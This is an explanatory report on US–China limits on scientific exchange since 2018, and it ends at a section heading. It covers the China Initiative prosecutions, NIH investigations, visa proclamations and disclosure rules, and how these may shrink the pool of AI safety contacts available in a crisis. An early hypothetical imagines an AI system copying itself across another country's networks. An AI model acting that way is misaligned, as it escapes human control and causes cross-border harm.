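# Restrictions on US–China scientific exchange and their effect on AI safety contacts

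## How scientific exchange produces people who can talk in a crisis

Since 2018 the United States and China have each restricted scientific contact with the other. The US government has prosecuted researchers, barred some students, put conditions on research grants and widened export controls. The Chinese government controls which scientists may travel abroad and what technical information may leave the country. Officials on both sides justify these measures as protection against spying and the loss of strategic technology.

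The measures reach well beyond artificial intelligence (AI), but they matter there because the United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and a dangerous system built in one could do harm in the other. Both therefore have a motive to keep up AI safety contacts, meaning joint research, expert meetings and official talks between Americans and Chinese about preventing serious harm from AI. Scientists who already know colleagues in the other country are obvious candidates to take part. It is unclear whether security policy on both sides is shrinking that group. No published study appears to measure this directly, so the evidence has to be pieced together from who stopped collaborating, who moved, whom organisers still invite and who can still go.

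### What a crisis-time network is

Suppose an AI system developed in one country starts copying itself across computer networks in the other. Officials there see the damage within hours but can't tell whether it comes from an attack, an accident or a criminal gang. A message through an embassy will probably bring a formal answer. The officials would also want to hear from an engineer in the first country who understands the system and whom someone in their own country has reason to trust.

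A crisis-time network is a group of people in rival countries who already know each other and can exchange reliable technical information quickly in an emergency. Its members need enough technical knowledge to avoid passing on rumours. They need to know each other personally, because a stranger's reassurance is worth little when it might be deceptive. They need access to decision-makers at home, because a warning that never leaves a university department has no effect. They also need permission to communicate, because a scientist who contacts a foreign counterpart without it may risk prosecution or the loss of their career.

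### The nuclear precedent

American and Soviet weapons scientists had the beginnings of such a network when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In 1988 the two governments had run the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side's scientists measured the yield of a nuclear test at the other's site. Its narrow aim was to agree on a way to measure yields for a treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons. Siegfried Hecker, who then directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that on the day of the Nevada test Soviet scientists sat across from him in the control room and later at a steakhouse, where one of them said the two sides should be doing joint science instead. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team, thought the real benefit of the experiment had been "the chance for interpersonal communications" with American physicists, according to the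 Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*.

Bunn (2016), reviewing *Doomed to Cooperate*, the participants' accounts that Hecker edited, describes what followed. In 1990 Mikhailov invited American weapons scientists to the secret cities that housed the Soviet laboratories. Hecker struggled to get approval from Washington and won over the energy secretary, James Watkins, only in early December 1991, weeks before the Soviet collapse. By February 1992 the laboratory directors were visiting each other. The laboratories began with basic physics, such as extreme magnetic fields. Much of the system guarding Russia's nuclear material had collapsed along with the state, and in 1994 they turned to this urgent problem, installing modern security and accounting equipment in a few buildings. Official efforts to solve it had been moving very slowly. Reciprocal visits began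 about three and a half years after the experiment, and the most important work began after about six.

All four requirements were present in this history. The scientists knew the subject and had met each other. As Russia's first minister of atomic energy, Mikhailov could shield the scientists under him. On the American side, permission was the hardest to get, and Hecker told Phippen that the governments opened up only gradually, by 1994.

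This story calls for some caution because the people telling it took part in it and are proud of it. Bunn, too, had helped shape the early cooperation. Politics also came first, since the joint tests grew out of the 1986 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Personal trust let people move quickly once politics allowed it, but it neither started the cooperation nor kept it going. After Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, Hecker's Russian colleagues said they could no longer serve as co-editors of the book. They and their American colleagues still knew each other well, in some cases after more than twenty years, but the Russians no longer had permission to take part.

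The Trump administration eliminated the post of an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency, and she left in July 2019, months before the coronavirus pandemic, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. Nobody can show that she would have learned of the outbreak sooner, or that Chinese officials would have let her pass the news on. Seligsohn's *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship* instead emphasizes the World Health Organization, which had eased tense moments between the two countries for decades. That failed during COVID-19, and the United States had no "effective way to interface with China in a crisis". On this account, institutions matter at least as much as friendships.

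### From a first meeting to a trusted contact

One can trace how strangers become contacts, though nobody has counted how many people do. It often starts at a conference, where two researchers hear each other's talks, argue over coffee and go home with an address and a rough idea of who knows what. Those few days make them acquaintances but build little trust.

A co-authored paper takes longer, often a year or more, and in that time each author learns whether the other shares data as promised, admits errors and reports results that did not work. Laboratory visits teach people things that are hard to learn from papers. The Americans who went to Russia in 1992 expected weak computer simulations, because Russian machines were much slower than their own. Their hosts showed them three-dimensional calculations of implosions, which Hecker described to Phippen as "exquisite". An outsider who has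 seen such work knows whose technical judgment to take seriously.

Doctoral study is the slowest way to build ties between the two countries, but it probably builds the strongest ones. A student from Beijing who spends five or six years in an American laboratory learns the language, the working vocabulary of the field, and has a fair sense of which colleagues exaggerate. After graduating, the student may stay in the United States and keep in touch with teachers and classmates in China, or go home and keep in touch with an adviser and labmates in America.

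Access to decision-makers comes later still, perhaps ten or twenty years on, when the former student runs an institute, advises a ministry or heads a company's safety team. No admissions committee can predict who will reach these positions, which is an argument for admitting many students rather than a few.

The hypothesis is that ordinary scientific exchange produces people who could talk in an emergency, and that restrictions on exchange reduce their number. It could be wrong in several ways. A handful of senior people who meet twice a year might be as useful in a crisis as thousands of former students. Researchers who have lost one route to each other might find another, through a third country or a company. Governments might silence private contacts just when they would be useful, in which case the size of the network hardly matters. Even if the hypothesis is right, the loss could be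 slow to appear. If contacts take a decade or two to mature, people who trained before 2018 will keep staffing the meetings for years, and the loss could go unnoticed until well after the policies that caused it.

### US–China research ties before 2018

Scientists were among the first Americans to deal regularly with the People's Republic. Small scholarly exchanges grew after President Nixon's opening to China in 1972, while the two governments still had no diplomatic relations (DeMarco 2024, *From Collaboration to Controversy*). In July 1978 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, took the heads of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health to Beijing. Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established relations.

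The United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and it wanted to sell technology. DeMarco notes that Benjamin Huberman, a White House science official, also listed building relationships with China's future leaders among the aims in 1979, so the idea that exchange produces useful acquaintances is as old as the agreement. Officials worried from the start that China would put American technology to military use, though they approved some plainly military-relevant items, such as communications satellites. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, warned the president that earlier Chinese enthusiasms for the West had each given way to unrest and xenophobia. He concluded that America had a "window" and should use it.

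The agreement provides for exchanges of scientists and students, joint projects and conferences, and leaves the details to about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The two governments renewed it for five years in December 2024. The agreement also gave Chinese students and scholars a framework for studying in the United States, which may have been its largest effect on personal ties between the two countries.

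American universities awarded about 34,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Caught in the Crossfire* that 17% of them, nearly 6,000, went to Chinese citizens on temporary visas. Most of these graduates began their studies before the restrictions. About 87% of Chinese recipients have stayed in the United States after graduating. As a result, many of the people in a crisis-time network who have close ties on both sides are Chinese-born scientists working in America. Far fewer Americans study in China. The Congressional Research Service cites 469 American students there in 2023, against 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States. The pandemic had reduced the American figure, but the imbalance is far too large for that to be the whole explanation. A policy that frightens or excludes Chinese-born scientists therefore affects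 the people who provide most of the network's connections between the two countries.

Between 2005 and 2017 the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors rose by more than 10% a year and peaked at roughly 55,000, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. By 2017 more than a fifth of all American papers with a foreign co-author had a Chinese one. AI safety followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner on American AI safety papers and has kept that position since. It also reports that most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, so even the top foreign partner accounts for a modest number of people.

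The outstanding example in industry is Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing. Microsoft opened it in 1998 with five employees under Kai-Fu Lee, a specialist in speech recognition, and planned to expand it to 100 (Microsoft 1998). The laboratory stood next to Tsinghua University and became a training ground for the Chinese AI industry. MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) records that its former staff include a chief technology officer of Alibaba, a president of Baidu and the founders of several start-ups.

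The careers of four researchers at the laboratory show how such a place can create ties between Silicon Valley and the Chinese industry when its people move on. In 2015 they published the laboratory's best-known paper, ResNet, which introduced a technique for building neural networks with many more layers than before. It became the most-cited paper in any field over the following years. The lead author, Kaiming He, and a co-author, Jian Sun, had been working together since about 2009. None of the four appears to have lived outside China before. In 2016 He joined Facebook's AI laboratory in California. Sun and Xiangyu Zhang went to Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded a self-driving firm in Beijing.

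MacroPolo's account gives no evidence on whether those ties would help people discuss an AI accident. The same history also explains why security officials worry. The US Commerce Department later put Megvii on its Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. Foreign organisations on the list may receive controlled items only under licence. Microsoft's wider position in China has since weakened. At least 15 of its branch offices and joint ventures there have closed in five years, and the company considered leaving entirely in 2023, according to *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. It stayed partly to keep access to Chinese engineers.

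### Official and unofficial talks

Relationships between scientists contribute to diplomacy at different levels, which diplomats number by how official they are. Track 1 means talks between governments. American and Chinese officials held a Track 1 meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Track 2 means informal contact between private citizens, such as academics or company researchers. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some government officials join them. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes these unofficial forms as they apply to AI.

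The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior scientists, are an example of unofficial contact. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University, signed the joint statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing and Nobel laureate in Toronto, signed those from Beijing and Venice.

Each level has only part of what a network needs in a crisis. Officials in Track 1 have authority and permission to speak, but they change jobs and may not understand the technology. Scientists in Track 2 understand it and may have known each other for decades, but they cannot commit anyone to anything, and their access to ministers varies widely. Track 1.5 can connect the two groups if the officials who attend report back to someone who listens.

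*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes such meetings as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. However, Guest and Williams point out that participants might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are. Some safety techniques also make AI more useful, so a frank technical discussion can advance both safety and usefulness. Guest and Williams recommend safer topics, including rules for testing models before release and ways an accident might unfold. The latter is close to what people would need to discuss in an emergency.

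### Where governments can break the chain

Governments control several points on the path from student to trusted contact. Under the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in 2018 against economic espionage, investigators mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin over matters such as undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions, according to Xie and colleagues. Funding agencies can restrict whom their grantees work with, and the Quincy Institute reports that the US Department of Energy has forbidden researchers it funds to collaborate with a growing list of Chinese universities. Proclamation 10043, a 2020 presidential order, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the US if they have ties to institutions that Washington connects to China's military. Export controls can require an American to get a licence before sharing certain technology with a Chinese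 colleague, even one in the same US laboratory. In China, an employer or authority can refuse a scientist permission to leave the country.

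## The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022, and attempts to revive it

The China Initiative began on 1 November 2018, when Attorney General Jeff Sessions said that Chinese economic espionage was rising rapidly and that "enough is enough". On the same day, according to VOA's *Justice Department Ramping Up Fight Against Chinese Espionage* (2018), a federal grand jury indicted Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, and UMC, a Taiwanese technology firm. Prosecutors accused them of stealing memory-chip designs from the American manufacturer Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, and a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

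When Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in 2018, he focused on industrial theft. By the time the Justice Department closed the programme in February 2022, it was best known for prosecuting professors over omissions from their grant forms.

### What the department set out to do

The Department of Justice's fact sheet for the initiative listed ten goals, most of which had little to do with universities. These covered trade-secret theft, foreign investment, telecommunications supply chains, bribery by Chinese companies and people who promote China's political agenda in the United States without registering as its agents. The second goal was a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", people who are not professional spies but pass technology to China. The fact sheet gave researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry as examples. John Demers,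 the head of the department's National Security Division, led the work with a senior FBI official and five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts. The districts included Massachusetts and northern California, which have many leading research universities.

Officials justified the programme by citing the Justice Department's caseload. About 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China. A study by the lawyer Andrew Kim for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, found a lower figure. Just under half of the defendants in economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020 were accused of stealing secrets for China's benefit, MIT Technology Review reported. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because the department's 80%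 refers to economic espionage in the strict legal sense, which means stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, while Kim counted cases under the Economic Espionage Act, which also covers ordinary theft between companies. Kim's data also include years when prosecutors focused less on China. Neither figure measures how much theft takes place, because prosecutors find more theft where they look for it.

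Kim also found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to face charges under the act and significantly less likely to be convicted. This could be because prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence, but defendants who stayed in China and never came to trial could also lower the conviction rate.

### From stolen secrets to grant forms

Convicting a professor of stealing trade secrets is difficult because most university research is meant for publication, so there is often no secret to steal. An undisclosed job in China is much easier to document, and an investigator who looks for spying and finds none may still find such a job. This probably explains much of the programme's shift towards research-integrity cases, which are prosecutions for hiding or misreporting foreign ties, usually on a grant form.

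Some people close to the initiative also blame pressure from above. John Hemann, a former federal prosecutor who tried early China Initiative cases, said in Law360's *'Overheated'* that the focus on Chinese scientists was "a shortcut to coming up with a solution to a tricky policy problem". Relations between the governments were bad, trade talks were making no progress, and the United States could prosecute on its own. Yang (2026), a civil rights advocate whose organisation campaigned against the programme, told a House committee that the Justice Department had pressed US attorneys' offices across the country to bring China cases, with no apparent reason to think such crimes were happening in every district.

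FBI director Christopher Wray cited about 1,000 investigations into attempted theft of American technology in February 2020, and more than 2,000 investigations that linked back to the Chinese government in June, according to Lewis's *Criminalizing China*. The June figure covers a wider category, so the number of investigations did not necessarily double. In April 2021 Wray told Congress that economic espionage cases tied to the Chinese government had risen by 1,300% in a few years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021).

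Prosecutions were far fewer. The department never explained how it decided what counted as a China Initiative case, so three journalists at the magazine that reported Kim's study, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao, built a database from press releases and court records. They published it in December 2021 as *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly nine in ten of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About half of the cases that prosecutors brought in 2020 concerned research integrity. About a quarter of all the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Many of the rest were awaiting trial or living in China, out of reach of an American court.

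Academics were a minority of the defendants but drew most of the attention. Rowe (2023), in *Academic Economic Espionage?*, counts more than a dozen high-profile prosecutions in academia since 2019.

### How a research-integrity case worked

These cases usually started with an application for federal money. Agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy ask applicants to list their positions and other sources of research funding, to check whether they have time for the project and whether someone else is already paying for it. A professor in Ohio might list her American post and an American foundation grant but leave out a summer appointment in Wuhan that comes with a salary and a laboratory. Her university would submit the form electronically, and the agency would pay.

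The main charges prosecutors could bring over the omission were making a false statement and wire fraud. A false statement to the federal government is a crime if the speaker knows it is false and it is material, meaning it could have influenced an official decision. Wire fraud is the more serious charge and carries up to 20 years in prison. It requires a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property, and an electronic message (here, the application) that helps carry it out. Neither charge requires proof that the professor gave China any secrets.

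That made the cases easy to start, but they were hard to win when the scientist had done the research the agency paid for, or when the rules of the time did not clearly require the missing information. Before 2018, many American universities encouraged their staff to build ties with Chinese institutions, and some agencies' forms were vague about which ties applicants had to report.

Anming Hu's case was the first of these to reach trial. Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, had NASA funding and a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. Congress forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral work with China, and prosecutors said that Hu had hidden the Beijing post to get around the ban. They charged him in February 2020 with wire fraud and false statements. At the trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted that he had used false information to put Hu on the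 no-fly list. Agents had watched Hu and his son for nearly two years. The jury could not agree, and that September the judge acquitted Hu on every count, finding no evidence that Hu had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for. Hu had spent more than a year under house arrest and had lost his job, though the university later took him back.

Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was one of the first researchers arrested under the initiative, in August 2019. Prosecutors said he had concealed a position at Fuzhou University in China. A jury convicted him in April 2022 on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. Robitzski's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative* notes that the trial judge threw out the three fraud convictions that September because nothing showed that Tao had obtained money through the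 deception. She sentenced him to time served on the remaining count, which concerned a conflict-of-interest form he had filed with his university. In July 2024 an appeals court voted two to one to overturn that conviction too, finding no proof that the form could have affected any federal funding decision. By then Tao had lost his post, and in 2025 he sued the university to get it back.

In January 2021, agents arrested Gang Chen, a heat-transfer specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy. They also cited millions of dollars from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that this money was for an agreement Chen directed between the two universities. The Wire China reported almost immediate outrage among his colleagues. A year later, prosecutors dropped the case before trial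 and admitted that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Energy Department officials had told them that the grant rules did not require Chen to disclose the affiliations, so the omissions could hardly have been material.

Charles Lieber's prosecution shows that some of the accusations were true. Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government programme to recruit scientists from abroad. The contract promised him up to $50,000 a month, plus more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. He denied taking part to Defense Department investigators, and he left income and a Chinese bank account off his tax filings. A jury convicted him on all six counts in December 2021.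 The judge sentenced him to two days in prison, which he had already served, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine. In 2025 he took up a post in Shenzhen. The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative*, a partisan attack on the initiative's closure, cites his conviction and eight other successes that the Justice Department listed for 2021.

Lieber's case differed from the others mostly in what prosecutors had to prove. They showed that he had lied when investigators questioned him directly and that he had not reported money he personally received. They did not try to show that he had defrauded an agency of its grant. Hu, Tao and Chen had left ties to China off forms, and in their cases the government had to show that the omissions mattered to a funding decision.

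None of these four men worked on AI, and none of the cases concerned AI safety. A few other defendants were closer to the field, including Kaikai Zhao, a doctoral student in machine learning at Indiana University. He was one of five visiting Chinese researchers whom the department had accused of hiding military ties on their visa applications, and it dropped the charges against all five in July 2021. If the initiative reduced AI safety contacts, it was probably mainly because researchers watched these cases and decided to avoid China. Someone considering an invitation to Beijing in 2021 could see that a colleague might lose his job and a year and a half to a case even if he was acquitted.

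### The investigations at the National Institutes of Health

Far more scientists lost their jobs because of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research in the United States, than because of prosecutors. In August 2018, before the China Initiative began, NIH director Francis Collins wrote to about 10,000 institutions, warning them about grant holders who concealed foreign support. NIH officials then began writing to universities about individual scientists.

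The procedure put most of the pressure on the university, because NIH awards a grant to an institution, which employs the scientist who does the work. NIH would send the university a letter that named a researcher, described the suspected problems (often a Chinese grant or appointment that appeared in a published paper but not in the application) and asked the university to investigate. If the answer did not satisfy NIH, it could demand money back or put the university's other grants at risk. The university therefore had an obvious reason to end the scientist's employment. No judge or jury heard the scientist's case, and there was usually no public record.

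Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science* in March 2023 that NIH had written to universities about 246 scientists. Of those, 103 had lost their jobs, and more than a fifth could not apply for NIH funding, some for as long as four years. About 81% were Asian, and China was the country of concern in about 90% of cases.

NIH officials maintained that they were uncovering real breaches. Michael Lauer, who oversaw the agency's grants to outside institutions, said in June 2020 that of 189 scientists under investigation, about 70% had failed to disclose a foreign grant and just over half had failed to disclose a place in a foreign talent programme. A few had broken the confidentiality of peer review, in which scientists read each other's unpublished proposals. Because universities settled most of these cases privately, outsiders cannot tell how many involved serious deceit rather than a badly completed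 form.

Some cases ended in court. Agents arrested Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, in Alaska as he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying about his Chinese ties on NIH grant applications. A judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison, a much harsher penalty than Lieber's.

### Why the department ended the programme

Matthew Olsen took over the National Security Division in late 2021, began a review soon afterwards and announced the end of the initiative on 23 February 2022. *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022) reports civil rights groups' complaint that the programme had fed a narrative of bias at a time of rising hate crime against Asian Americans. It also reports scientists' complaint that the grant-fraud prosecutions were creating a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear investigation or punishment.

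Olsen conceded only part of this. He said that putting cases under a China label had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for people with ties to China. He did not say that the department had used a lower standard, and he insisted that genuine security concerns had driven the cases. He also argued that prosecutors depend on dissidents and emigrants to report harassment by Chinese agents inside the United States, and that these people will come forward less often if they distrust the department.

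Olsen promised stricter review of academic cases. His division would supervise them directly and weigh the evidence of intent, whether the omission was material, whether it had any connection to national or economic security, and whether a civil or administrative penalty was enough. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their earlier disclosures would be less likely to face charges. A serious check on materiality would probably have stopped the case against Chen before his arrest. However, these were rules of prosecutorial discretion, which a later administration can drop without congressional approval.

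The rest of the work continued under a new Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, which also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. Olsen said the department would "be relentless in defending our country from China", and it has kept prosecuting espionage, hacking and export violations. In January 2026 it won a conviction against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI secrets. A think-tank listing, FDD's *Bureau of Industry and Security*, calls this the first successful prosecution of Chinese economic espionage involving AI. Ding's case is much closer to the thefts Sessions described in 2018 than to the prosecution of a professor over an incomplete form, and prosecutors won it without the China Initiative.

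### Attempts to revive it

Republicans in the House of Representatives have tried two routes to bring the programme back. One is through the report that the House Appropriations Committee writes to accompany the Justice Department's annual funding bill, which can include instructions to the department. In its report for fiscal 2026, the committee called ending the initiative "deeply irresponsible" and directed the National Security Division to set up an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence aimed at American businesses, research institutions and academia. The committee advanced the package by 34 votes to 28 in September 2025 (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*).

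Twenty-four members of Congress objected in a letter (Office of Rep. Chu, 2025), noting that Congress had rejected similar language in each of the two previous years and arguing that closing the initiative had not stopped agencies from pursuing Chinese espionage. More than 1,000 academics also signed a protest, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026). Negotiators removed the instruction, and the House passed the funding package without it on 8 January 2026 (date from the House Select Committee on China's *House Passes Select Committee National Security Wins in Funding Legislation*, 2026). Chen, who is still a professor at MIT, welcomed the result but warned that it was "not the end". Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial 'China Initiative' fails* reported that the effort had failed.

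The proposal returned in a separate bill, H.R. 1468, which the House Judiciary Committee approved by 14 votes to 9 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) would create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, in the National Security Division for six years. It repeats the 2018 goal on non-traditional collectors almost word for word, including the mention of researchers in laboratories and universities. It defines such a collector as anyone outside the intelligence profession who gathers sensitive technology "on behalf of, or for the benefit of" a foreign government. The words "for the benefit of" could cover a scientist who had no dealings with any government.

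The bill would give the new office its own resources, separate from those of other programmes against hostile states, which would reverse Olsen's decision to treat those states together. The attorney general would have to report to Congress each year on ten subjects, including the initiative's progress, China's use of AI for espionage and the economic loss from theft. The list does not include failed prosecutions or the effect on American research. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1468, Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) projects almost no extra spending. *AAJC Condemns Bill Aiming to Reinstate Failed “China Initiative”*, a statement by Advancing Justice – AAJC, the civil rights group that Yang leads, calls the bill a revival of the old programme under a different name, and the bill's wording largely supports that description.

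The bill went to the full House on 15 June 2026. A predecessor got further, passing the House in September 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 1398* (2024) records a vote of 209 to 206 to bring that bill to the floor the day before it passed.

The funding bills for fiscal 2027 gave Congress another chance to revive the initiative. The House committee approved its bill for the Justice Department by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026). In early June the Senate's committee pulled its version from the calendar, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Neither step settles what the final law will require the department to do. In the previous round, the House committee approved the instruction, but it was dropped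 in the final negotiations.

Prosecutors can investigate more scientists without an act of Congress, and some lawyers say they are already doing so. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" and described a large rise in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). The article also mentions Wang Danhao, a Chinese semiconductor researcher who died at the University of Michigan in March 2026, shortly after federal agents had questioned him. The timing alone does not show that the questioning led to his death.

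Fisher gave no figures, and a defence lawyer mostly meets people in trouble, so his account cannot establish how big the rise is. He said most of the investigations had not led to charges. Agents had stopped his clients at the border or searched their homes, and neither event would appear in a database of prosecutions like the one journalists compiled in 2021.

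## US limits on visas and research funding, 2018 to 2026

Visa and funding rules affect far more people than the China Initiative, under which prosecutors charged a few dozen academics at most. Visa officers decide which Chinese scientists can come to the United States to study, work or speak, and funding agencies decide which colleagues in China American scientists can work with while receiving federal money.

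### Shorter visas and cancelled visas, 2018

In June 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields, such as robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing, to one-year visas. Previously they could get five-year visas. Students who are already enrolled can generally stay until their course ends, even if their visa expires, because the visa is only needed to enter the country. But students who went abroad after their visa expired, whether to see family or attend a conference, needed a new one to return and might wait months for it. This made travel risky, so the limit probably did most harm to the short visits home that keep students in touch with former teachers and classmates.

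The US embassy in Beijing also cancelled the ten-year visas of some Chinese specialists on relations with the United States, as Wu reported in *United States voids 10-year multiple-entry visas for some Chinese researchers*. The two governments had agreed in 2014 to give each other's business visitors and tourists visas valid for up to ten years. One researcher told Wu that the embassy had given no explanation and that every future visa would require an interview. The cancellations seemed to affect only a small number of people at institutes of American studies, but those people are obvious candidates for unofficial "Track 2" talks, so even a few cancellations could matter. Others in China complained that visa reviews had become so slow that researchers were calling off trips.

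### Proclamation 10043

Proclamation 10043, issued in May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the US on student (F) or exchange (J) visas if they have ties to an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of using civilian research to strengthen the armed forces. As Kang explains in *Visa Restrictions and the Scrutiny of Chinese Scholars in the United States*, a tie can mean having studied at such an organisation, worked for it or received its money. Undergraduates are exempt.

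Applicants cannot easily tell whether the test excludes them, because the government has never published a list of the organisations that count. The test also takes an applicant's past into account, so someone with a first degree from Beihang University, a Beijing institution with close links to the aerospace industry, could be refused a visa to do a doctorate on AI safety in California. The proclamation exempts fields that would not help military-civil fusion, but a consular officer is unlikely to count AI as one of them.

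By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation. In fiscal 2021, the first full year, it refused nearly 2,000 applications, equal to about a third of the number of Chinese students who earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2020. The refusals include master's students and visiting researchers, so the two groups differ, but the comparison shows that the measure is large enough to affect who trains in America. The count also excludes people who expected a rejection and applied to Britain or Singapore instead.

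The Biden administration kept the proclamation, which lasts until a president ends it. Kang describes continuing visa denials and revocations that often follow no clear pattern. Officials defend the broad test by pointing out that Chinese universities mix civilian and defence work, so they can tell little from a degree about which kind a student did.

### The 2025 plan to revoke student visas

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or studying in "critical fields". The State Department declined to give examples of those fields, according to APS News' *Chinese students to retain visas; National Academies seeks to cut red tape* (2025). About 277,000 Chinese students were then in the country.

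Rubio's plan lasted about two weeks in its original form. On 11 June Trump posted that Chinese students would keep their access to American universities as part of a pending trade deal, and that their presence "HAS ALWAYS BEEN GOOD WITH ME!" He did not withdraw the 2020 proclamation. Kang reports that the administration scaled back the plan but continued to scrutinize applicants more closely. That month the State Department also began asking student and exchange applicants to make their social media accounts public.

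The reversal left most students with the same access as before, but it made that access part of a tariff negotiation. Applicants in China now have to consider whether a trade dispute could end a six-year degree halfway through. Some good applicants will go elsewhere for that reason alone, and counts of refused visas will not include them.

### Which visa a visiting scientist needs

A Chinese scientist who wants to spend a year in an American laboratory normally needs a J-1 exchange visa. The host university sponsors the visit and issues a form, which the scientist takes to an interview at a US consulate. A scientist coming only to speak at or attend a short conference usually applies for a B-1 business visa, which requires no university sponsor.

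Proclamation 10043 covers J-1 exchange visas but not B-1 business visas. A professor whose degree came from a military-linked university may therefore be able to give a talk in Boston but not spend a year there. AI safety researchers can still hold short meetings, but the long visits that let them judge each other's work become harder to arrange.

Applications of both kinds can fail in other ways. The officer may doubt that the applicant will go home afterwards, which is the ordinary ground for refusing a temporary visa, or suspect that the applicant plans to take controlled technology out of the country. The officer may also send the file to Washington for a security review with no fixed deadline, and the visa may arrive after the conference has ended. Border officers can still question travellers with visas on arrival or turn them back.

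Organisers can avoid some of these limits by holding meetings in China or a third country. A funding agency may then require an American academic who attends to account for the trip.

### What American researchers must disclose

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) on 14 January 2021, the day agents arrested Gang Chen. It is the basis of current research security policy, the rules meant to stop foreign governments from misusing or improperly acquiring American research. It required funding agencies to standardise what they ask applicants about foreign ties. Researchers must report outside positions, paid or unpaid, and other sources of research support, including in-kind support. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run research security programmes covering areas such as foreign travel and staff training.

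The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* lists disclosure requirements, training for researchers, bans on certain foreign recruitment programmes, and requirements that agencies share information and assess risks. Clearer disclosure rules help scientists with Chinese ties, because a researcher who knows exactly what to report is less likely to face a case like Chen's.

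But agencies can also use researchers' disclosures to decide whom to fund. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025, has reviewed proposals for foreign influence since June 2023 under a policy based on NSPM-33, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). A foreign tie may therefore count against an application even if the scientist reports it honestly.

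### The SAFE Research Act

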